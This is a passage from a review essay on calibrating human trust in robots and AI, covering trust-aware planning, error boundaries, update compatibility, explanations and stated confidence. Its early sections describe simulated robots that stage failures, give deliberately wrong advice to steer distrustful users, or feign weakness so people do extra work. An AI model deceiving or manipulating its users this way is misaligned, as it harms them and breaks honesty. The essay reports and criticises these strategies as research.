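For comparison, the researchers simulated a robot that chose its actions to keep trust as high as possible. It started with the glass because people were likely to take the glass away at that stage, so they wouldn't see the robot fail. If it did fail, they also had less trust to lose. This plan can leave a person with high trust in a robot that breaks nine glasses out of ten, because she never saw it handle one.

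In 10,000 simulated runs of each plan, the robot that could lower trust scored −1.36 on average and the trust-maximising robot scored −1.65. The 2019 version gives −1.33 and −1.67, and describes the difference as small (0.1 standard deviations). Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising trust can harm performance, and the result supports this.

But this result is weak support for staging failures. Both averages are below zero, the score a person would get by moving everything herself. If she knew that the robot was bad only with glasses, she could move the glass herself, leave the rest to the robot and score 2.9, which is more than 4 points better than maximising trust. Staging failures improves on maximising trust by only about 0.3 points.

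These experiments tested this behaviour only on simulated people, who respond to a staged failure as they would to a real one because the model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. A real user who found out that the robot had dropped the bottles on purpose would have reason to see this as an integrity violation and to wonder which of its other failures were genuine.

### Rewarding a robot for earning trust

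A robot may also lower trust because distrust makes a person easier to steer. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searches 15 sites for threats and advises a person at each one whether to put on heavy protective gear before going in. Using the gear takes time, and going without it risks injury.

How much the robot gained from honesty depended on what people do when they distrust it. If they fall back on their own judgement, the robot does best by giving good advice, because its sensors give it better information than they have. If they do the opposite of what it recommends, it can get them to take the right action by recommending the wrong one, so it can steer a person who reliably does the opposite as easily as one who reliably obeys. When a person's trust was middling, making her distrustful was sometimes faster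 than earning her trust, because in this model a failure moved trust twice as much as a success.

To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust. The bonus starts at about 30 points at the first site and shrinks to 0.04 by the fifteenth. These are the average results for an accurate robot when the person's trust starts at 0.33 out of 1, with scores closer to zero being better:

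| What the robot's planner assumes a distrustful person does | What she really does | Score without bonus | Final trust without bonus | Score with bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
| The opposite | Uses her own judgement | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Uses her own judgement | Uses her own judgement | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |
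| Uses her own judgement | The opposite | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |

The bonus lowered the score by 65 points when the simulated people did the opposite of what the robot advised, because the robot gave up manipulative advice that worked. It raised the score by 46 points when the planner wrongly assumed that they would do the opposite. When trust started high, the bonus barely lowered the score. Even with the bonus, the robot still gave manipulative advice at the last site, where it had no future dealings with the person to consider. The study doesn't show whether people treat a distrusted robot this way, because it had no human participants and Guo and colleagues took the idea from research on how people treat each other.

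Setting the size of such a bonus is difficult, because a large one could make the robot neglect its task. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to limit the damage. Their bonus after each step is

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Φ is a score for the person's trust, and γ discounts later rewards. Without the discount, the bonuses add up to the final score minus the starting score. If the score goes from 5 to 7, then to 4 and then to 8, the bonuses are 2, −3 and 4, a total of 3. The robot can't collect extra by losing trust and winning it back. Because the total depends only on the starting and final scores, a designer can limit the range of final scores to guarantee that the robot gives up no more than a chosen amount of task reward, ε.

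They tested this in another simulation of the search task, in which people who distrusted the robot tended to do the opposite of what it advised. At the first site the danger looked low (6%), so the honest advice was to leave the gear off. With ε at zero, the robot gave this advice only when trust was high enough for people to follow it. With ε at 30, it also did so at somewhat lower levels of trust, and with ε at 300, in most cases. An allowance of 300 is large, since the worst outcome at a single site, meeting a threat without protection, carries a penalty of 110.

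In both studies, the bonus for trust is in effect a bonus for accuracy, because trust has no other source in these models. The 2021 robot earns the bonus whenever its advice turns out right, and the 2023 score rises only when the robot performs well. A chatbot can also gain trust by sounding confident or by steering its user away from questions it would get wrong. A bonus based on how much users say they trust the chatbot would reward that behavior too.

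### Misleading people into doing more work

In Chen and colleagues' work, the robot and its user share a single score, so even a staged failure is meant to help them both. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied what happens when a robot and a person have partly different goals.

In one example, a robot and a person set a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry on the same turn. Both get a point for every plate on the table and lose points for the plates they carry themselves. The person doesn't know how many points the robot loses for carrying plates. If she did, the robot would bring all four plates. Instead, it brings only one. She concludes that carrying more must be hard for it and brings two herself.

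| | Plates brought by the robot | Plates brought by the person | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's costs | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot's behaviour | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points by misleading her, while she loses 2 and there is one plate fewer on the table. Suspicion alone doesn't always protect her. Losey and Sadigh also modelled a person who knows that the robot might be misleading her, and she still ended up carrying two plates if she started out with no idea how hard carrying was for the robot. The trick failed, and the robot carried all four plates, when she started out fairly confident that carrying was easy for it.

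Misleading someone doesn't have to harm her. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person that it placed little weight on reaching the goal, so she took over. Overall, the result was better for both of them than when the robot pushed towards the goal throughout.

Losey and Sadigh also ran a small study in which ten volunteers used a keyboard to help a simulated robot balance a pole on a cart. The robot helped throughout in half of the trials, but in the other half it first pushed the wrong way to get people to do more of the balancing. People did more, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They also became less likely to recognize the robot's goal. On a 7-point scale, their agreement that it was trying to keep the pole upright was 5.60 when it helped throughout and 3.45 when it first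 pushed the wrong way, even though the goal was the same in both cases. Yet they felt they understood the robot about equally well in both.

The study shows that a robot can mislead people without their noticing, but it is weaker evidence that trust made them vulnerable. It didn't measure trust, and anyone trying to save a pole that is already falling has to work harder, whether or not they trust the robot.

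The study had a helpful purpose. In physical rehabilitation, a robot that helps too much can leave the patient with too little exercise. But a therapist could explain that the robot will sometimes hold back, and the patient would still get the exercise. This suggests testing any method of managing trust by asking whether it would still work if the person knew about it. Moving the bottles first passes, since people can still learn from watching the robot do it. Bringing one plate in order to look weak fails, and so does dropping a bottle on purpose.

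### Aiming for accurate trust

One reply to the charge of manipulation is that a robot should aim for accurate trust instead of high trust. Chen and colleagues describe their robot this way because it raises trust that is too low and lowers trust that is too high. In their 2023 study, Guo and colleagues include a version of their bonus that rewards the robot when trust moves towards a target level, but they didn't simulate it.

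This is a better goal than high trust. It removes the reason to keep people from seeing failures, as the trust-maximising robot did with the glass. But it doesn't restrict the methods the robot can use. In Guo and colleagues' model, trust falls only when the robot gives bad advice. If a person's trust is above the target, the bonus therefore rewards the robot for giving bad advice. In the search task, that could send the person into a dangerous building without protection.

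A single target level of trust is also too coarse. The table-clearing robot deserves complete trust with bottles and almost none with wine glasses, but Chen and colleagues' model has only one level of trust for everything. Dropping bottles lowers that level, which makes the person more likely to take the glass herself, but also more likely to take things the robot handles perfectly. The false evidence about bottles makes it harder for her to tell which objects the robot can handle.

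### Telling people about the limit

The simplest alternative to a staged failure is for the robot to tell the person that it often breaks glasses. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on this. The first is that their arm can't speak. That is a good reason for that arm but not for robots in general, which could use a warning light or a label. The second is that they doubt people would listen. Tesla told its customers not to trust its Autopilot system too much and to keep their hands on the wheel, but a driver may ignore the warning after thousands of miles without trouble.

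That objection is a serious one for a general warning given long before the danger. It has less force against a specific request at the moment the robot reaches for the glass. In the simulated task, such a request wouldn't need perfect obedience to beat staged failures. If people heard it and left the robot everything except the glass, it would score better as long as 46% of them took the glass. Even if it made them so nervous that they moved all the other objects themselves, 83% would be enough. (Both figures come from setting the average score equal to −1.33.)

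*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) studied a different robot, which collected objects while a person supervised it. The robot could try by itself or ask for help, and the person could also step in unasked. The researchers used one set of experiments to estimate how trust changes, and their estimates suggest that asking for help with a difficult object can raise it. In a second set, a policy based on those estimates performed better than the best policy that ignored trust.

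By asking for help, a robot may be able to get it where it needs it without making itself look worse than it is. But the study didn't compare asking with failing on purpose, and the effect on trust is an estimate from a model. If asking for help raises trust, a robot rewarded for trust could also learn to ask when it doesn't need to, which would waste the supervisor's time and make its requests less informative. Tying requests to the robot's actual chance of failure would avoid this. Of the replies considered here, telling people about the robot's limit is the most convincing, because it gives them the fact they need and leaves the decision to them.

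### Penalising failures that nobody sees

Zahedi and colleagues suggest a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching, along with a rapid loss of trust, to keep a robot from seeking complete trust when its model of the task may be wrong.

In the rover example, the astronaut leaves the rover unwatched on 76% of tasks at the highest level of trust and 51% at the next level down. If the rover has a 1% chance of failing on any task, and an unwatched failure carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the expected penalty is 7.6 points per task at the highest level and 5.1 at the next. The rover should then avoid the highest level unless being there saves it at least 2.5 points per task in other ways. If its chance of failure were 10%, the saving would have to be at least 25 points.

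How well the penalty works depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own chance of failure. If an overconfident robot estimates that chance at zero, the expected penalty is also zero, and the robot will seek complete trust as it did before. Designers could reduce this problem by setting a minimum chance of failure that the robot's planner must assume. Zahedi and colleagues haven't tested the penalty in an experiment, so nobody knows how large it would have to be with real supervisors.

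The penalty also doesn't stop a robot from lowering trust dishonestly. A robot that loses points for unwatched failures has an incentive to make its supervisor watch, for example by deliberately dropping a bottle. If the designer rules out deliberate failures and the robot can ask the supervisor to watch a particular step, the same penalty gives it an incentive to ask when it is most likely to fail.

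## Can a simpler, less accurate system be the better partner?

If people know that a table-clearing robot breaks only wine glasses, they can work around it. A robot that dropped things just as often but at random would be harder to work with, because people would have to watch it constantly or accept the breakages. A robot can make its actions easier to understand by following the plan people expect. Developers can similarly make a whole system's failures easier to predict, sometimes by giving up some accuracy.

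### Learning where a system errs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A user who knows this boundary can accept the system's advice where it is right and do the work herself where it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues argue that she will learn the boundary more easily if a short rule describes it, if the rule has few exceptions, and if each case has few features to keep track of.

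They tested this with an online game in which workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker could accept the answer of an AI called Marvin or press a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and the button earned nothing. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them, and workers could earn much only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

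In one worker's game, Marvin made mistakes on small circles. After losing money, she began to override it on small red circles, then lost more money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

Workers earned more when Marvin's errors all fit one combination of features (such as red and square) than when they fit either of two (red and square, or small and round). They also earned less when the objects had more visible features. But adding a feature to a single combination raised earnings, because it made the errors more specific. A longer rule therefore isn't always worse for the user. The clearest harm came from a second, separate group of errors.

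The rule was also harder to learn when it had exceptions. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, workers still improved with practice. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, only about half of the workers chose correctly, and that share barely rose with practice. These workers also had less to gain from learning the rule, because accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside it earned 4 cents when Marvin never erred on such objects, but only 1 cent on average when it erred on 15% of them (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

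Each version of the game had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That probably also removed some people who tried but never found the rule, so the results may overstate how easily people learn the rule.

### A worked example: 90 right or 85 right?

Suppose system A is right in 90 of 100 cases, and nobody can tell which ten it gets wrong. Its user can only follow it, so together they get 90 right.

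System B is right in only 85 of 100 cases, but all 15 of its errors fall in a recognisable group of 20 cases, such as handwritten invoices. The user follows B on the other 80 and gets them all right. She does the 20 herself with 90% accuracy, which adds 18 and brings the total to 98.

The example assumes that she already knows the rule, recognises every case in the group, never overrides B outside it, and can do the work well. It also treats all errors as equally bad and her time as free. Some of these assumptions can slip a long way before A becomes the better partner:

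- Her accuracy on the 20 cases only has to be above 50%.
- If she recognises just some of the group and follows B on the rest, she needs to recognise about 39% of it.
- If she could spot some of A's errors, she would need to find nine of the ten for A to win.

The time she has to spend is a more serious problem. B gives her eight more right answers than A but makes her do 20 cases by hand, which is two and a half cases for each extra right answer. That extra work is worth it for drug doses but probably not for sorting holiday photos.

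She also has to learn the rule. If she follows B blindly for the first 100 cases, she will be five right answers behind a user of A and need about 63 more cases to catch up. Someone who uses a system only a few times should probably choose A.

### When an update breaks the rule

An update can make a user's knowledge of a system's errors out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), also by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, describes a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

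Suppose the old version made five errors in every 100 cases, and she caught them all by checking its advice on younger patients. The new version makes only two, but she misses both because they are in cases she no longer checks. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 98%, even though the AI's rises from 95% to 98%.

To measure this problem, the researchers propose a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

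An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. The doctor's new version is still right in 93 of the 95 cases the old one got right, so it scores about 0.98. This score doesn't take into account where a user has learned to trust the system. The researchers also have a stricter test, which an update passes only if it is still right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. To use this test, developers would need to know what each user trusts the system with, which is hard when it has many users.

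In another version of the Marvin game, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some workers, the update introduced no new kinds of error. If Marvin had erred on blue squares, for example, it might now err only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin became just as accurate but erred on different objects, and they earned less than if it had stayed the same.

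The payoffs made this result likely. Even a worker who knew the new rule perfectly could earn only about 15 cents more over the last 75 rounds, while accepting a single wrong answer cost 16 cents. If a wrong answer had cost only 4 cents, it would have taken four to wipe out the gain. Unfamiliar errors are therefore most likely to outweigh an improvement when mistakes are expensive and the improvement is small.

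Ordinary training can produce very incompatible updates. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models performed better but had compatibility scores of only 0.40 to 0.76. A 25-fold increase in data is an extreme update, so these scores may exaggerate the problem for a mature product.

Developers can reduce it by penalising new errors more heavily during training:

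new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. They could also train the new version to imitate the old one, but it would then tend to copy the old version's mistakes too.

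The game measured earnings, so it doesn't show whether people would resist an update or ask for the old version back. A company could find out by letting some users keep the old version of its chatbot and comparing how many errors each group misses.

### Training a system for the team's score

Developers could also train a system to maximise how well it and its user perform together. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tried this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021) with a system that recommends one of two answers and states its confidence. The user either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself.

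A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving a case costs her λ points of effort. If the AI's confidence is p and she is right a fraction a of the time, the two choices are worth, on average:

- accepting: p − (1 − p)β
- solving: a − (1 − a)β − λ

Accepting the AI's answer is at least as good for the user as solving the problem herself when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β), where p is the AI's confidence, a is her accuracy, λ is the penalty for her effort and β is the penalty for an error. In the main tests she was always right (a = 1), an error lost 1 point and her effort lost half a point, so she accepted answers with at least 75% confidence. She ignored answers below that level, so their accuracy made no difference to the team. A model could do better for the team by improving on the cases she accepts, even if it got worse on the others.

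This argument is sound, but the results on real data don't support the method. These are the figures for the simpler of the two types of model tested, with payoffs per case:

| Data | Accuracy, trained for accuracy | Accuracy, trained for the team | Team payoff, trained for accuracy | Team payoff, trained for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% | 48.2% | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% | 73.9% | 0.594 | 0.575 |
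| Death in hospital | 88.1% | 87.7% | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | 49.9% | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Artificial data built to show the effect | 85.8% | 69.3% | 0.593 | 0.654 |

The new training usually raised the *expected* payoff, which gives partial credit based on the model's confidence in the correct answer. But the payoff from actual right and wrong decisions fell on all four real datasets, with both the simpler and the more complex type of model.

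In the FICO and reoffending rows, the payoff of 0.500 is exactly what a perfect person earns by solving every case alone (1 point minus half a point of effort). The retrained models were right only about half the time, so they had apparently become so unsure of their answers that the simulated user ignored them. The more accurate models had saved her some work.

Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively for better models on simplified versions of the data. On the real datasets, the largest improvement in actual payoff was below 0.01. They used a simulated user instead of human participants, and it always treated the AI's confidence as accurate. Their work shows that accuracy can be the wrong goal, but it doesn't yet show that developers gain much by choosing a different one.

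### A short rule can still be hard to find

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reached a similar view in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, which came out of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They suggest that people may work better with a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI than with a more complex and capable one.

In their study, people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base and could hand some of their soldiers to an AI. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks. Under one hidden rule, the AI's soldiers stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

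That rule is as short as many of Marvin's, but the researchers found that players didn't get significantly better at understanding or using the AI until they saw explanations of its behaviour. Some players decided the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others made up human motives for it, such as being scared of big enemies. After the explanations, players often used their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the corner where the AI would fail.

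A rule about when a system fails helps only if it uses features that people already notice. Marvin's workers had only a few visible features to consider, while StarCraft players had a whole battlefield to watch and no reason to check whether their number of marines was odd or even. Similarly, people would notice whether an invoice is handwritten, but they might take months to discover that a system fails when the invoice number is odd.

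The study compared people's play before and after explanations but didn't compare a simple AI with a complex one, so the remark about simpler AI is a suggestion it didn't test. Explanations may also let people work well with the more capable system, which would remove the need to simplify it. Another option is to tell users the rule, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes doing through short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases.

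### Partners in a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build stacks of cards in order. They can't see their own cards and can help each other only through limited hints, so they have to work out what a partner means by each move. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with two kinds of AI partner without telling them which was which. One followed rules that people had written, and the other had learned the game through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

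Teams scored no higher with the learned partner than with the simpler one, and people strongly disliked the learned partner and preferred the simpler one. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, an account of the study, reports that people found the learned partner unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well. This doesn't show that a team would do better overall with a partner that scores lower but is easier to understand.

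A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), had 241 people play with a range of AI partners. The team's final score only weakly predicted which partners people preferred. People seemed to like a partner less when it made moves that looked irrational, such as discarding a card that it had enough information to identify as playable.

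However, the study used only eight AI partners, and one of them chose its moves at random. That partner threw away playable cards on about 4% of its moves in games between AIs, compared with 0.5% or less for the others. With so few partners, people's dislike of the random one could account for much of the apparent link.

People's preferences still matter when they can choose whether to use a system, because a partner that adds two points to the score doesn't help someone who has stopped playing with it.

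### Choosing which errors a system makes

A less accurate system can also be the better partner because its errors are easier to fix. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them, a task in which one missed face could reveal someone's identity.

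A "restrained" AI suggested only faces it was at least 80% confident about. A "zealous" AI started with every detection above 1% confidence, then removed duplicates and boxes that appeared only briefly. The zealous AI caught more faces but also marked more things that weren't faces. An annotator could delete a false box from a whole clip in two clicks, but might have to draw a box around a missed face and adjust it over many frames.

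| | No AI | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy of annotator and AI | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hours per 30-second video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

(Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of boxes that were right with the share of faces that had a box.)

The zealous AI was less accurate alone, but annotators using it finished 20% sooner than those with the restrained AI and missed fewer faces. When Xu and colleagues later took both AIs away, the people who had worked with the restrained one were slower than either of the other groups. Experienced annotators who had used the restrained AI also missed more faces than those who had used the zealous one. The researchers suggest that people who worked with the restrained AI had come to see its gaps as acceptable.

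This is the most realistic of these experiments, with 3,466 hours of paid work, but its two AIs differed in their tracking software as well as in how readily they acted. The researchers had designed the more active AI's software around the habits of annotators in pilot studies, while the less active AI used software meant to run without people. Some of the time saved may be due to that design.

The result also depends on the job. These annotators had to check every frame anyway, so they couldn't respond to false alarms by ignoring the AI, the way someone might ignore an oversensitive smoke detector. If a false alarm took an hour to investigate and a missed case took a minute to fix, the restrained AI would probably be the better choice.

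### Do the same lessons hold for language models?

Chatbots are a difficult case for this approach because users can ask them for almost anything, so the features that might predict an error are nearly unlimited. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that people would find such a system's error boundary hard to learn. But there is little direct evidence, and *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

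The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues came close to testing whether people benefit when a tool's errors follow a clear pattern, but the errors followed one for every participant. The experiment needed another group, whose tool made the same number of errors at random, for comparison.

An experiment with a writing assistant suggests that general knowledge of a system does not make up for not knowing where it errs. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. The researchers led some of them to think about the assistant's structure. These people understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Perhaps understanding the assistant made them comfortable enough to stop checking its suggestions. Telling them which kinds of sentence it tended to get wrong might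 have worked better, but that would need its own test.

### When the system far outperforms the person

Simplifying a system makes less sense when its user can't do the work well herself. Suppose an AI is right in 97 of 100 cases and its user, working alone, is right in 70. If she follows it blindly, she gets 97 right. Even if she could spot its three errors and do those cases herself, she would get only about two more right, so misplaced trust loses her about two right answers in 100.

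Suppose a developer replaces it with system B, which is right in 85 cases and makes all its errors in a recognisable group of 20. She gets 94 right: 80 by following B and 14 of the other 20 by herself. Even if she recognises the group every time, she gets three fewer right answers with the simpler system, a larger loss than misplaced trust caused. She also has 20 extra cases to do herself.

The formula for accepting advice leads to the same conclusion. With the costs used in the team-training tests, someone who is right 75% of the time or less should accept any answer the AI gives with at least 50% confidence. An AI choosing between two answers always has at least that much confidence in the one it picks. If its confidence is accurate, the person should accept every answer, so the most accurate system is the best partner.

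Even an AI that outperforms a doctor on average may do worse in particular cases. Bansal and colleagues point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that the doctor may know something missing from the records given to the AI, such as whether a patient takes her medication. The doctor can override the AI in such cases without reducing its accuracy in the others.

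## Does transparency keep trust accurate over time?

A doctor who knows that her patient skips his tablets can overrule an AI that doesn't know it. Usually, though, her only clues to whether the AI is right are the ones it provides. Developers call almost any such clue transparency, but the word covers at least four things, which should help in different ways. A navigation app could offer all of them:

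- An explanation gives the reason for an answer, such as a closed bridge. The driver can reject the route if she has just seen that the bridge is open.
- Stated confidence gives the chance that the answer is right, such as 70%. She can save her own checking for the doubtful cases.
- A plan or log lists the steps the app will take or has taken. She can stop a bad step in advance or find it afterwards.
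- Outcome feedback shows how the answer turned out. Over many trips, she can learn how far to trust the app, and where.

Transparency is better judged by how well calibrated it makes users' trust, both overall and from case to case, than by how much it increases that trust. According to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, many people believe that users will trust a system more if they can see how it works. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Suppose an app finds the fastest route 60% of the time and a driver thinks it does so 90% of the time. If feedback lowers her estimate to 65%, transparency has worked, even though a survey would show that she trusts the app less.

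### Explaining a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students on an online course who graded each other's essays. An algorithm combined the grades and corrected for harsh or careless graders. Each student received their grade in one of three messages. The shortest gave only the grade. A longer one also explained that the algorithm had adjusted for the graders' bias and accuracy. The longest added the raw grades and showed how the algorithm had changed them.

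Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The students had also graded themselves, and he counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than 2 points below the student's own estimate.

| Message | Trust after an expected grade | Trust after a disappointing grade |
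|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

When students saw only their grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the others did. Explaining the grading procedure closed this gap, but it returned when students were also shown the raw grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused students or drew their attention back to the bad result.

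However, the gap closed because trust was not only 0.70 points higher among disappointed students who saw the procedure, but also 0.48 points lower among the other students who saw it. Transparency had no significant effect on trust overall. The sample was also small, with 30 to 39 students per message before they were divided by disappointment. And because the trust score included understanding, an explanation could raise the score without making students more willing to accept their grades.

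The experiment doesn't show whether trust became more accurate. In earlier research, similar adjustments had made peer grades 30% more accurate, so the explanation gave students a good reason to trust the procedure in general, but it didn't help them judge their own grades. If a student's classmates had misread her essay, she was right to distrust the result, and an explanation that reassured her made her trust less accurate.

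### When explanations persuade

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence, while other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most telling words in a review or gave a short written argument for a logic question.

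On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88%. On the other tasks, adding an explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy either, compared with showing only the answer and confidence.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's errors on books, which may have taught them to be careful.

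They also tried giving arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure AI less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. Even though accuracy hadn't clearly improved, 70% of participants in the beer task called the AI's help useful when a person wrote these explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

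Earlier studies often found that explanations helped, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with predictions and explanations from an AI, while the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate, almost anything that makes people agree with it will raise their score.

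Suppose an explanation raises the share of right advice people accept from 85% to 90%, and the share of wrong advice they accept from 50% to 60%. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, the number of sound decisions (accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice) rises from 78 to 80. If it is right in only 50, the number falls from 67.5 to 65. In both cases people have become worse at separating right advice from wrong, but the number of sound decisions reflects this only when the AI is less accurate.

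### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people accept wrong answers when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. An explanation doesn't prevent this if checking it takes as long as doing the task. For example, when words in a beer review are highlighted as an explanation, the reader must still read the whole review to know whether those words are typical of it.

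The researchers tested their idea in five studies with 731 people in total. An AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and in the main tests it was right 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path to the suggested exit. If the exit was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so a person could find the error by following the path instead of solving the maze.

Highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits in the small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. Writing the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up") didn't help, because people had to trace every step themselves. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, with three wrong exits each, so the true rate may not be zero.

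When 114 people did large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, they accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate, as this account predicts. If an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answers perfectly earns an extra 20% of the bonus on average. That is 10 cents per maze at the higher rate but only 0.2 cents at the lower one, which is hardly worth the effort of checking.

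The same kind of information can help or fail, depending on how easily people can use it to find errors. The mazes made errors unusually easy to find because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. But a chatbot can support a wrong answer with an explanation that has no obvious fault, and reading it carefully may only make the answer more persuasive. Vasconcelos and colleagues also gave people no feedback during the main part of each study, because they wanted opinions of the AI to stay constant. Their results concern how much people rely on an AI at a given level of trust, and don't show how explanations change trust with use.

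### Confidence in numbers and words

Stated confidence can help people divide their attention if the AI is right more often when it reports higher confidence and people know what its numbers mean. The 89% accuracy on beer reviews does not establish that stating confidence helps, because Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer without it. The answer alone may have produced much of the gain. They had also first corrected the model's poorly calibrated confidence scores.

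Users can make some of this correction themselves. In a 2026 experiment by Li and Steyvers, people using an overconfident AI judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. That was almost the same as the 18% for an AI with well-calibrated confidence. People learned to reject the wrong answers without rejecting the right ones, which is good evidence that trust can become more accurate with use.

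Li and Steyvers suggest that developers may be able to accept some miscalibration, especially where removing it would make a system less accurate. This seems reasonable for a system that people use often and whose errors soon become obvious, but it is much riskier for a medical chatbot. Participants in their experiment learned the answer after every trial, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact may never find out, or may find out only by being harmed. Even with constant feedback, participants adapted only after being misled for a while.

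Language models often express confidence in words, which are harder to check than numbers. If a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each, about 70 should be right. There is no such standard for "I think". A model might use that phrase both for answers that are right 95% of the time and for answers that are right 55% of the time, in which case it wouldn't help the user tell them apart. If the model hedged only on the weaker answers, the phrase would be useful even without an exact meaning.

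The research agenda *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' statements of confidence are often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It proposes testing whether people's trust is more accurate when they see reliability figures based on an agent's measured behaviour. It also lists as an open question which expressions of uncertainty non-experts can understand and act on. The people in Li and Steyvers' experiment saw only percentages, so their success doesn't show that users can learn to interpret hedged wording.

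### Plans that look right

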